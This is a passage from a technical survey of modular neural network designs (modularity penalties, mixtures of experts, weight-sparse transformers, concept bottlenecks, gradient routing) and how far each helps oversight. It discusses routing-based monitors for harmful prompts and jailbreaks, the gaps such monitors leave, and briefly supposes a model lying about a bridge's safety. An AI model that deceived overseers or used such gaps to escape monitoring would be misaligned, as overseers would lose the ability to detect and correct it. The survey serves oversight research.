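Suppose four units form a chain, A–B–C–D, with links of strength 10, 1 and 10. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, only the weak link crosses between them. Each group has a volume of 10 + 11 = 21, so the normalized cut is 1/21 + 1/21 = 2/21, or about 0.095. Grouping A with C and B with D makes all three links cross, so the normalized cut is 21/21 + 21/21 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups.

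Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups. This share is 5% for the first grouping and 100% for the second.

A large network has too many possible groupings to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one by giving each unit a few coordinates that place strongly linked units close together, then grouping nearby units.

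### How modular ordinary networks are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used this score in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* to look for groups in networks that nobody had trained to be modular. Their paper replaced *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which did the same for small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units. After training, the researchers pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four groups, and compared it with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, so a lower normalized cut in the original must come from how training arranged them.

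Some of the networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step.

| Images | Dropout | Normalized cut | After shuffling | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
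| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the networks were more modular than chance, but not by much. Even in the best case, about 43% of a group's link strength led outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. The 2020 paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The slight modularity seems to come from learning something. Networks that memorized random labels for 3,000 images of noise were all more modular than their shuffled copies, while networks that failed to learn the labels of 60,000 such images were not. The 2021 paper also tested six standard ImageNet classifiers trained by other researchers, and they were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

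### The accuracy cost of a lower cut

Filan and colleagues also trained for modularity directly. They penalized the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the graph, which are all zero when the network falls into four disconnected pieces. They couldn't penalize the normalized cut itself, because it depends on a choice of groups that doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The test network was tiny, with three hidden layers of 64 units, and its inputs were digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The scores below are for 12 groups, so the maximum is 12.

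| Network | Normalized cut | After shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalized | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalized, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty barely reduces accuracy holds only before pruning, when the penalized networks were less modular than their own shuffled copies. The penalty had lowered the cut by making the weights more uneven in size, which would lower it for any arrangement of those weights. The arrangement itself became more modular than in the ordinary networks only after pruning, and there the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%.

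A method that takes less computation sets up the modules before training and does not intervene afterward. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then multiplied the starting weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. This made simple networks more modular without reducing accuracy, but had little effect on convolutional ones.

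### Penalizing long connections

Brain-inspired modular training does not define any groups in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every unit a position, with each layer in a row and the rows stacked above one another. They then made long connections expensive, as they are in the brain:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over all weights of length × size).

A similar term penalizes the biases. If every connection had the same length, the penalty on the weights would be an ordinary sparsity penalty, which pushes all weights toward zero equally. But longer connections are penalized more, so training tends to keep short ones, and units that work together often form visible clusters.

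Training can get stuck with long connections because gradually replacing a useful one requires weakening it first. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the positions of units during training. About every 200 steps, the program selects the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with the unit in its layer that would reduce the penalty most.

Suppose two inputs are at positions 0 and 1, two hidden units are at the same positions in the row above, and the rows are 0.1 apart. A weight of 2 connects each input to the hidden unit diagonally opposite. If length is the sideways distance plus the distance between rows, each connection has a length of 1.1, and the total penalty is 2 × 2 × 1.1 = 4.4. Swapping the hidden units, along with their weights, reduces the penalty to 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 without changing the function the network computes. This example ignores the hidden units' outgoing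 connections, whose lengths would also change.

The method worked well on problems with a known structure. One network had to compute two formulas, one using only the first and third inputs and the other only the second and fourth. It split into two halves with no visible connections between them. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, so the network made a third more errors. On one formula the loss rose elevenfold, although it was still small.

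Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. It developed three clearly separate modules, but they did not have separate functions. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one was removed. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but three reliable voters would usually still give the right answer without one of them. The modules seem to have depended on each other for almost every answer. An overseer looking at the diagram might expect to be able to remove one of three functions, when there was only one.

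Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find automatically. To find the units that detect closed loops in images of digits, Nainani patched activations from an 8 into a 3, and from a 6 into a 5. Nainani reports that brain-inspired training gave better and sparser circuits than the alternatives, and gave them faster. However, the network was a small digit classifier, and units that change its answer from 3 to 8 may respond to features of an 8 other than its loops.

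### Modules for moving in different directions

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its agents moved around small grids in three tasks. In two, they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, once on a flat grid and once on a three-dimensional one. In the third, they had to reach the correct one of two keys.

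Soligo and colleagues kept the swaps but replaced each weight's penalty with

log((length − c) × size + 1),

where c is a constant that sets how much length matters compared with size. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. If length − c is 1, two weights of size 1 cost 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single weight of size 2 costs log 3 = 1.10. The original penalty would charge the same for both. After the main training run, the researchers pruned the smallest weights and trained for a while longer without the penalty.

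Soligo and colleagues also wanted to find modules automatically rather than by eye. They started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups with more internal links than chance would produce. It tends to break up a neural network's modules, partly because each input connects to so many units. They therefore left out the inputs at first, then assigned each one to the group it was most strongly connected to. Next, they merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One score measured how much of each group's weight stayed inside it. The other measured how well the groups matched a second grouping, based on which units' activations rose and fell together.

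The modules corresponded to directions of movement, which the researchers confirmed by disabling individual modules. Disabling a module by setting all its parameters to −50 reduced movement along one axis by 83% in one network and 95% in another. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up-and-down movement by 91%, but disabling the other reduced sideways movement by only 42%.

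The side effects depended on the task. In the obstacle tasks, agents with a disabled module reached the goal less often, but the share of their actions that failed did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions. In the key task, disabling a module reduced the number of successful up-and-down moves per failure from 37 to 9. Reversing the signs of the module's parameters instead led to 103 failures for every success.

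This is the best evidence that a modularity penalty can produce parts an overseer could use, because the researchers found the modules and predicted what disabling them would do. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the resulting networks had about 90% fewer parameters.

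However, the tasks were unusually easy to divide. The inputs were coordinates and the actions were steps along those coordinates, so each axis could mostly have its own network. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong, it developed only one module. The diagram still exposed a flaw because the network was sparse. It showed strong connections from the opponent's position, which the agent was relying on because that opponent always followed the ball. The researchers removed this input and retrained the agent to cope with other opponents.

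### Penalizing links between fixed groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler penalty that can run on language models. They divided the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W into numbered groups and defined its clusterability as

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same group) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

C is 1 when no weight crosses between groups, and about 1/k with k equal groups and unstructured weights. The training loss is the prediction loss minus λC, so it falls as C rises. Golechha and colleagues usually made four groups by cutting each layer into equal blocks of consecutive units. They had tried starting from groups found by spectral clustering, but the advantage disappeared during training. That makes sense because the numbering of units in an ordinary network is arbitrary.

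C is easy to raise. With four groups, Pythia-70m, a small language model, started with a C of 0.24, about what chance would give, and reached 0.97 after two passes through the finetuning data.

Because C squares the weights, it overstates how separate the groups are. With four groups, each unit has three times as many possible links to other groups as to its own. If every link between groups is a tenth as strong as every link within one, C is 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.01) = 0.97, even though the links between groups make up 0.3 / 1.3 = 23% of the total link strength. In their language models, Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the MLP blocks, so the attention blocks could still move information between groups.

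On CIFAR-10, the penalty made circuits smaller. For each category, the researchers removed weights one at a time for as long as the network could still recognize that category. The ordinary network needed 61% more parameters per category than the modular one.

Golechha and colleagues argue that the penalty must have reorganized the network, because it acts on only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters. They may have miscounted, since the penalty acts on the weights between groups, and dividing a layer of 64 by 64 weights into four groups leaves 1,024 weights inside the groups and 3,072 between them. Their argument still holds, because 3,072 is only 1.1% of the parameters. Penalizing so few weights probably has this effect because they determine whether many others matter. Each unit that feeds this layer has 4,096 incoming weights. If a category needs only one of the four groups, pruning can discard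 the other 48 units and their 196,608 incoming weights.

### Smaller circuits without more specialization

Smaller circuits are easier to study, but they don't guarantee that each module specializes. One module could contain small, overlapping circuits for trucks, cars and ships. Golechha and colleagues tested for specialization by running the network with only one module switched on, and then with only that module switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But when they divided the ordinary network into arbitrary blocks, those blocks also specialized in particular categories.

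A one-layer transformer also learned modular addition perfectly with every weight matrix divided into separate groups. It appeared to use the same trigonometric method as ordinary transformers.

The language models showed little sign of specialization. Gemma, a model with about a billion parameters, was trained on several kinds of chemistry questions, but hardly any module specialized in one kind, with or without the penalty. For GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues interpret the same figures in two incompatible ways. They say in the main text that only one or two of the four modules could predict most examples alone, but in an appendix they say that three often could. In a separate test on one layer of the modular GPT-2, none of the modules could predict 80% of the examples alone.

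The effect on accuracy is also unclear. Golechha and colleagues conclude that overall performance did not fall, but they also report that the modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one. They give the modular CIFAR-10 network an accuracy above 95% in every category, which is so high for such a small network that they probably measured it on the training images. They acknowledge the main result, that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

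Firmer numbers come from an outside test, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026), which trained a small convolutional network with the same penalty on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The network reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a different set of 100 categories, the penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy.

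Rossigneux and Haroun also measured how much information the most active of the four modules gave about a photograph's category. The maximum is log 4 = 1.39. The modular network scored 0.049 and the ordinary one 0.036, so the most active module gave almost no information about the category in either. Their own method, which makes the modules compete and leaves only the most active one switched on for each photograph, scored 0.649 with an accuracy of 57.8%.

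Switching modules off gave a result less unfavorable to the penalty. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the module that was most often the most active for it. For each module they removed, they then compared the drop in accuracy on its own categories with the drop on the rest.

| Network | Drop on the module's own categories | Drop on other categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
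| Ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Penalty on links between groups | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 21.9 points |
| Competing modules | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |

By this measure, the penalty made the modules about twice as selective as the ordinary network's blocks, while the competing modules were no more selective than those blocks. But the penalty distributed the categories unevenly, and in the next layer they were concentrated in the equivalent of only 1.7 of the four modules. Even in the best case, removing a module lowered performance by 15.5 points on categories that supposedly belonged to other modules, which is far too much damage for an overseer who wants to remove only one function.

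### Why separate wiring can leave functions mixed

The main objection to all these penalties is that they change the wiring, whereas overseers care about what each part does. In Béna and Goodman's two-module network, the modules specialized only when almost no links joined them. The modularity score Q doesn't reflect how much the last few links matter. It rises only from 0.48 with ten of the 625 possible links to 0.498 with one, although ten links can carry much more than the single bit that the modules needed to exchange.

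Golechha's clusterability score has the same weakness. It measures the size of the weights between groups, and later layers can amplify a weak signal, so even with a score of 0.97, a lot of information could still pass between groups.

Béna and Goodman also found that specialization can change while the network is running. Their network processed its input over several time steps, and they could choose when the modules began to communicate. With many links between the modules, each specialized in its own digit at first but lost most of that specialization as soon as communication started. When the researchers added new random noise to the images at every step, specialization kept falling because exchanging information remained useful. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules first specialized in the visible digit. An overseer who tested a module at one moment could therefore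 give it a label that was wrong a few steps later.

### When wiring and function line up

Béna and Goodman's experiments also suggest that a shortage of resources is one condition under which modular wiring does lead to specialization. The number of links between modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, their size mattered instead, and they divided the work only when each had too few units to recognize both digits alone. Forcing their output through a bottleneck of five units increased specialization further. In the preprint, Béna and Goodman advise designers either to make the links between modules extremely sparse or, perhaps better, to induce specialization some other way.

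The other condition is that the task can be divided. Specialization fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, because one digit then helped predict the other. It rose when the modules' inputs came from different sets of letters. They also cite earlier studies in which changing environments or learning several tasks at once favoured modular networks.

Filan and colleagues found a similar effect in the wiring of networks trained without any modularity penalty. They showed networks two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were always the same. In the other, they were different, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. Networks trained on the second version were more modular relative to their shuffled copies. Liu's pair of unrelated formulas and Soligo's axes of movement also fit this pattern, since both tasks had largely independent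 parts.

Modular wiring can therefore produce specialized modules, but the conditions are hard to meet in a language model. Tight limits on communication can reduce accuracy, as they did when Béna and Goodman removed links from their network. The capabilities that overseers worry about are also hard to separate from the rest. Knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous draws on the same vocabulary and much of the same biology as knowing how to make a vaccine, so the two are more like a pair of matching digits than a pair of independent ones. Even if a penalty did separate them, it would not determine which module learned which, so the developer would have to search for the dangerous one after training unless labels on the training data had assigned that knowledge to a particular module.

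## Experts, sparse weights and named concepts

Developers can also build divisions into a network's architecture, where training cannot remove them. The most common way is a mixture of experts, which replaces each layer's MLP block with many smaller ones and runs only a few of them for each token. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note that the ten top-ranked language models with published architectures were all mixtures of experts. Developers adopted the design to save computation, so any benefit for oversight is a by-product.

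### How the router works

The smaller blocks are called experts, and a component called the router picks which ones to run. The router multiplies a token's activations by a learned matrix to give each expert a score, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer runs the experts with the largest weights, multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and adds the results.

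Suppose three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the layer runs two experts per token, its output is

0.67 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x),

where E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the experts' outputs, and the third expert does nothing. (Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1.) Command A+, a model from the company Cohere, has 128 experts and runs eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. It therefore uses about 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time.

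Developers don't specify what each expert is for. Without a correction, the router tends to send everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss that rewards using all the experts about equally.

For every token and layer, an overseer can read off exactly which experts ran. How much that reveals depends on what the experts do.

### What experts specialize in

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, has many loosely related jobs rather than a single subject such as medicine or law. For each expert, they identified the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster,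 while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts might not specialize by subject. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features share units in superposition. Load balancing may also work against specialization, because using all the experts equally on a batch of text that is mostly about medicine spreads medicine across them.

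Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*, concluding that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert, and a second model used the label to pick out passages in which the expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. Lasy and colleagues' explanations scored only 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, although the tests differed. Herbst and colleagues based each label on the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the output, so a label may describe an expert's strongest activity but miss much of its routine work.

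They also found that single units inside experts detected 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, better than single units in ordinary models did. But for each concept they compared the best expert in any layer with the best layer of an ordinary model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, which gives it far more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

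Individual units may be a better guide to subject matter than whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the units across all of a layer's experts by how much each unit contributed on text about a subject. Across six models, the top 6.25% of units overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of text on the same subject, but by only 15 to 24% between subjects. Most of the units specific to one subject were in 13 to 23% of the experts, but those experts were used for other subjects too. An expert that is more active than usual on medical text is therefore not necessarily specialized in medicine.

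### Routing records as a monitor

A monitor can use the overall pattern of routing if it differs between safe and dangerous uses, even when individual experts don't have clear roles. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that counts how many of a prompt's tokens go to each expert and uses a linear classifier to turn the counts into a risk score. It infers the counts from activity on the chips that run the model, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing anyone's prompts.

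Lv and colleagues trained the classifier on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on a collection it hadn't seen. Across four models, the classifier scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one 92 to nearly 100% of the time. With a fixed threshold, it classified 85 to 98% of the prompts correctly.

These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work in practice. Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful ones. This stops the classifier from relying on sentence structure, but lets it succeed by detecting dangerous words, which a toxicologist might also use in a harmless request. They also tested jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The harmless prompts in that test apparently were not disguised, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the disguise instead of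 the harm.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misclassifies 5% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the harmful prompts.

Lv and colleagues' monitor also stops before the model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routing on the prompt does not predict routing during the answer. For some prompts with different meanings, the model used nearly the same experts while reading, and its routing diverged only once it began to answer.

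Even a complete routing record leaves out much of what the model computes. The router's matrix gives one score per expert, so with 128 experts it can respond to at most 128 directions in the activations, which usually have thousands of entries. For example, if the activations are (2, 1, 5), and the scores for experts A and B are the first and second entries, the router favors A. Changing the 5 to −5 doesn't affect that choice, but it can completely change what A computes.

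Ye and colleagues separated the part of the activations that affects routing from the part that doesn't. In six models, information about a token's identity, its position and the language of the text was mostly in the part that doesn't affect routing, especially in the middle layers. After a layer's experts process that part, some of it affects the next layer's routing, so a later layer's routing record may show information missing from an earlier one, though this isn't guaranteed.

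They also found that a token's path through several layers is more informative than its expert in any single layer. In one model, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they came before a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through nine middle layers tended to have related meanings, even in different languages. Lv and colleagues' monitor discards the paths because it counts each expert's tokens separately.

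Like a map fitted after training, routing records contain no information that is unavailable to a probe on the activations, so they are mainly useful where privacy or storage costs rule out keeping the activations. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical prompts from their data, they recovered no exact names, dates or conditions, though they could detect cancer-related prompts better than chance.

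### Switching off experts

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that an expert's activity is a poor guide to how much it matters. In three models, they ranked the experts active on a token by four statistics, including how often the router chose them. They then compared the damage from switching off the highest-ranked expert with the damage from switching off the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics reliably predicted which would hurt the model more. An overseer who tries to remove a capability by switching off the experts most active when the model uses it may therefore fail.

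Redundancy among experts is part of the reason. In several of OLMoE's early and middle layers, switching off seven of a token's eight active experts in one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. Doing the same in the last layer raised the loss by 0.431.

Switching off a group of experts throughout the model does more damage. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this in Command A+ for three languages and three abilities. They chose the 16 experts that the router most favoured for each kind of text and recorded their predictions in advance. For each language, the table shows how much the loss rose on text in that language and the largest rise on another language. It gives the same comparison for abilities.

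| Experts switched off | Rise on their own text | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | not reported |

To count as a module, a group had to matter more than 16 random experts and affect its own text at least three times as much as any other, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Only the Arabic group passed. It still wasn't clean enough for an overseer, because it also raised the model's loss on English by 0.43, which increases perplexity by 54%.

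For other groups of experts, the results depended on the measurement. Switching off the mathematics experts barely affected the model's loss on general-reasoning answers, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on a general one. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively.

The method may also have hidden some modules. Salomone and colleagues appear to have switched off experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. The numbering in each layer is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer needn't have anything in common with expert 30 in the next. A group chosen separately in each layer might have been more selective. Salomone and colleagues did not test any safety-related abilities.

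A single expert can sometimes have a large effect on a model's output. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model in which switching off one expert cut the probability of "brain" following "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert influences medical text, but not that medical knowledge is confined to it.

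Much smaller experts might separate knowledge more cleanly. Jungwoo Park and colleagues tested this in Monet (2025), a language model with 262,144 experts in each layer. To make that many experts practical, they built each one from two parts, each with 512 versions, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. They switched off the experts associated with one academic subject at a time and reported that the model lost accuracy mainly in that subject. They also switched off experts associated with programming languages and with toxic text.

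This is closer to what an overseer needs than the results for Command A+ are. But each part belongs to 512 experts, so deleting the weights of one unwanted expert would damage hundreds of others. The overseer has to block the expert in the router instead, which leaves its weights in the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights could unblock it.

### Assigning experts in advance

Developers can also decide what each expert will learn. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a language model with one expert for each domain of text, such as legal or medical documents. A document's source determines which expert trains on it, so an overseer knows each expert's training data. After training, a developer can combine experts to handle a new kind of text, add an expert, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain.

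Knowledge can bypass this structure in two ways. All the domains share the model's attention blocks, so what those blocks learn from medical text can remain after the medical expert is removed. The labels are also coarse, so if someone on a discussion forum explains how to culture a virus, the forum expert learns it.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) gives each data owner a separate expert. Owners train their experts privately, alongside a frozen copy of a model trained on public text, and the developer combines the experts afterwards. Because one owner's data never updates anyone else's parameters, leaving out that owner's expert removes everything the model learned from that data. A learned router offers no such guarantee. However, the model may still know some of the same facts if the public model learned them from other text.

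Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners (2025), from a group led by Badr AlKhamissi, who also worked on Topo-Omni, has four experts modelled on human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. The researchers started from a pretrained model and used selected examples of each kind of thinking to make the experts specialize. Removing an expert caused large drops on tests of its specialty. Salomone and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers can train clean modules into a model, even though few emerged on their own in Command A+.

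An overseer can see which kind of thinking the model is using and can steer the model by favouring one expert. But the categories are too broad for removing dangerous knowledge, because harmful and harmless plans would use the same experts.

### Holding most weights at zero

In a mixture of experts, nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so the calculation within it is as hard to follow as in an ordinary MLP block. A weight-sparse transformer has no experts, and nearly all its weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then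 has few enough connections for a person to follow.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation, so that those units carried no information about the input. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model, which had no such limit. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

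One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. An early MLP block has one unit that is active for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

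Reading a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. Another model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average. When they tested a long list, the model wrote one closing bracket where it needed two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

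The visible connections in a weight-sparse model are the whole model, so nothing can bypass them, but an overseer can still miss things. The researchers found each circuit by running a known task, so a harmful behaviour that no test triggers would remain among the unexamined connections. A circuit's units also take part in other computations. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. More complex tasks use larger circuits, in which concepts are still spread over several units.

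The main obstacle is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models had lower loss and smaller circuits, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

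Researchers were still working at about this scale in 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with 416 million weights to suggest steps in mathematical proofs. In the sparsest, 90% of the weights were zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It also warns that one weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

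Gao and colleagues suggest using small sparse models to study large dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They propose training sparse models with bridges on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal. But an overseer would then be studying the sparse model, and the dense model could contain mechanisms that the sparse one doesn't reproduce.

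### Passing predictions through named concepts

Another design leaves most of the network unchanged and makes its final step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. A module between the transformer's last layer and its output represents the activations as a sum of named concepts and a remainder. Each concept has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token.

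An ordinary model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activations by a list of weights for that word. When the activations are a sum, the score is too:

score = (contribution of concept 1) + (contribution of concept 2) + … + (contribution of the remainder).

In an invented example, "virus" has a score of 6, with 3.5 from the concept of infectious disease, 1 from computer security and 1.5 from the remainder. An overseer can read these contributions directly, with no approximation. Setting the strength of the infectious disease concept to zero lowers the score to 2.5.

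Steerling-8B learned to predict both words and concepts from about 1.35 trillion tokens of text. Nobody could label that much text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens.

Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models differed in other ways too. Better evidence comes from smaller models that the researchers trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module reduced performance only slightly, that this reduction did not grow with scale, and that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on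 the remainder.

Topographic language models lack a scaling comparison like this one, although its precision is limited. The curves predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, a margin about as large as the gap between TopoLM and its ordinary counterpart. The module increases the parameter count by 4%, and Madsen and colleagues expect that increase to fall below 1% in frontier models.

They also report correcting the model's behaviour without retraining, by identifying the concepts behind an unwanted output and raising or lowering their strength. Because the concepts feed directly into the output, an edit is certain to change the word scores. But the edit comes after the transformer layers, so it suppresses what the model writes about infectious disease and leaves the information in the earlier layers intact. Related concepts and the remainder can still raise the scores of the same words.

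The obvious way for a model to bypass the named concepts is to use the remainder. The remainder has to exist because even 33,000 concepts can't describe everything in a text, but an overseer could at least raise an alarm when an answer depends heavily on it. A harder problem is that the labels describe what is in the text. If a model lied about whether a bridge was safe, the concepts behind its answer might be engineering, bridges and safety, just as they would be if it told the truth.

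## Routing dangerous knowledge into removable modules

In DEMix, all documents share the attention blocks, so those blocks can learn knowledge meant for one expert. Gradient routing addresses this by controlling which parameters each training example can change. For example, a developer could confine most of what a model learns from virology papers to a small group of units, then delete those units before releasing the model.

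### Data filtering, the standard to beat

An alternative is data filtering, which removes dangerous documents from the training data. Researchers treat it as the reference standard for removal, because finetuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons). Its stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of documents. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check, which used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, lasting more than ten times longer than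 earlier safeguards applied after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and any method that removes knowledge from the parameters has this weakness. Filtering has other drawbacks of its own. A developer who wants one model for the public and another for vaccine researchers has to train twice. The model also learns from any dangerous document the filter misses.

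The second drawback may be less serious than it looks. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text with a 7,000th of the compute, whereas matching a model trained with document filtering took about a 30th. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and even a poor classifier worked well if the researchers set it to remove more text and trained the model for long enough. Gradient routing therefore has to offer something filtering doesn't, such as several versions of a model from one training run, or better removal when labels are missing and stricter filtering would remove too much useful text.

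### Masking gradients by label

A training program adjusts a network using a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The program computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label. A 1 in the mask lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. The mask doesn't affect the forward pass, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

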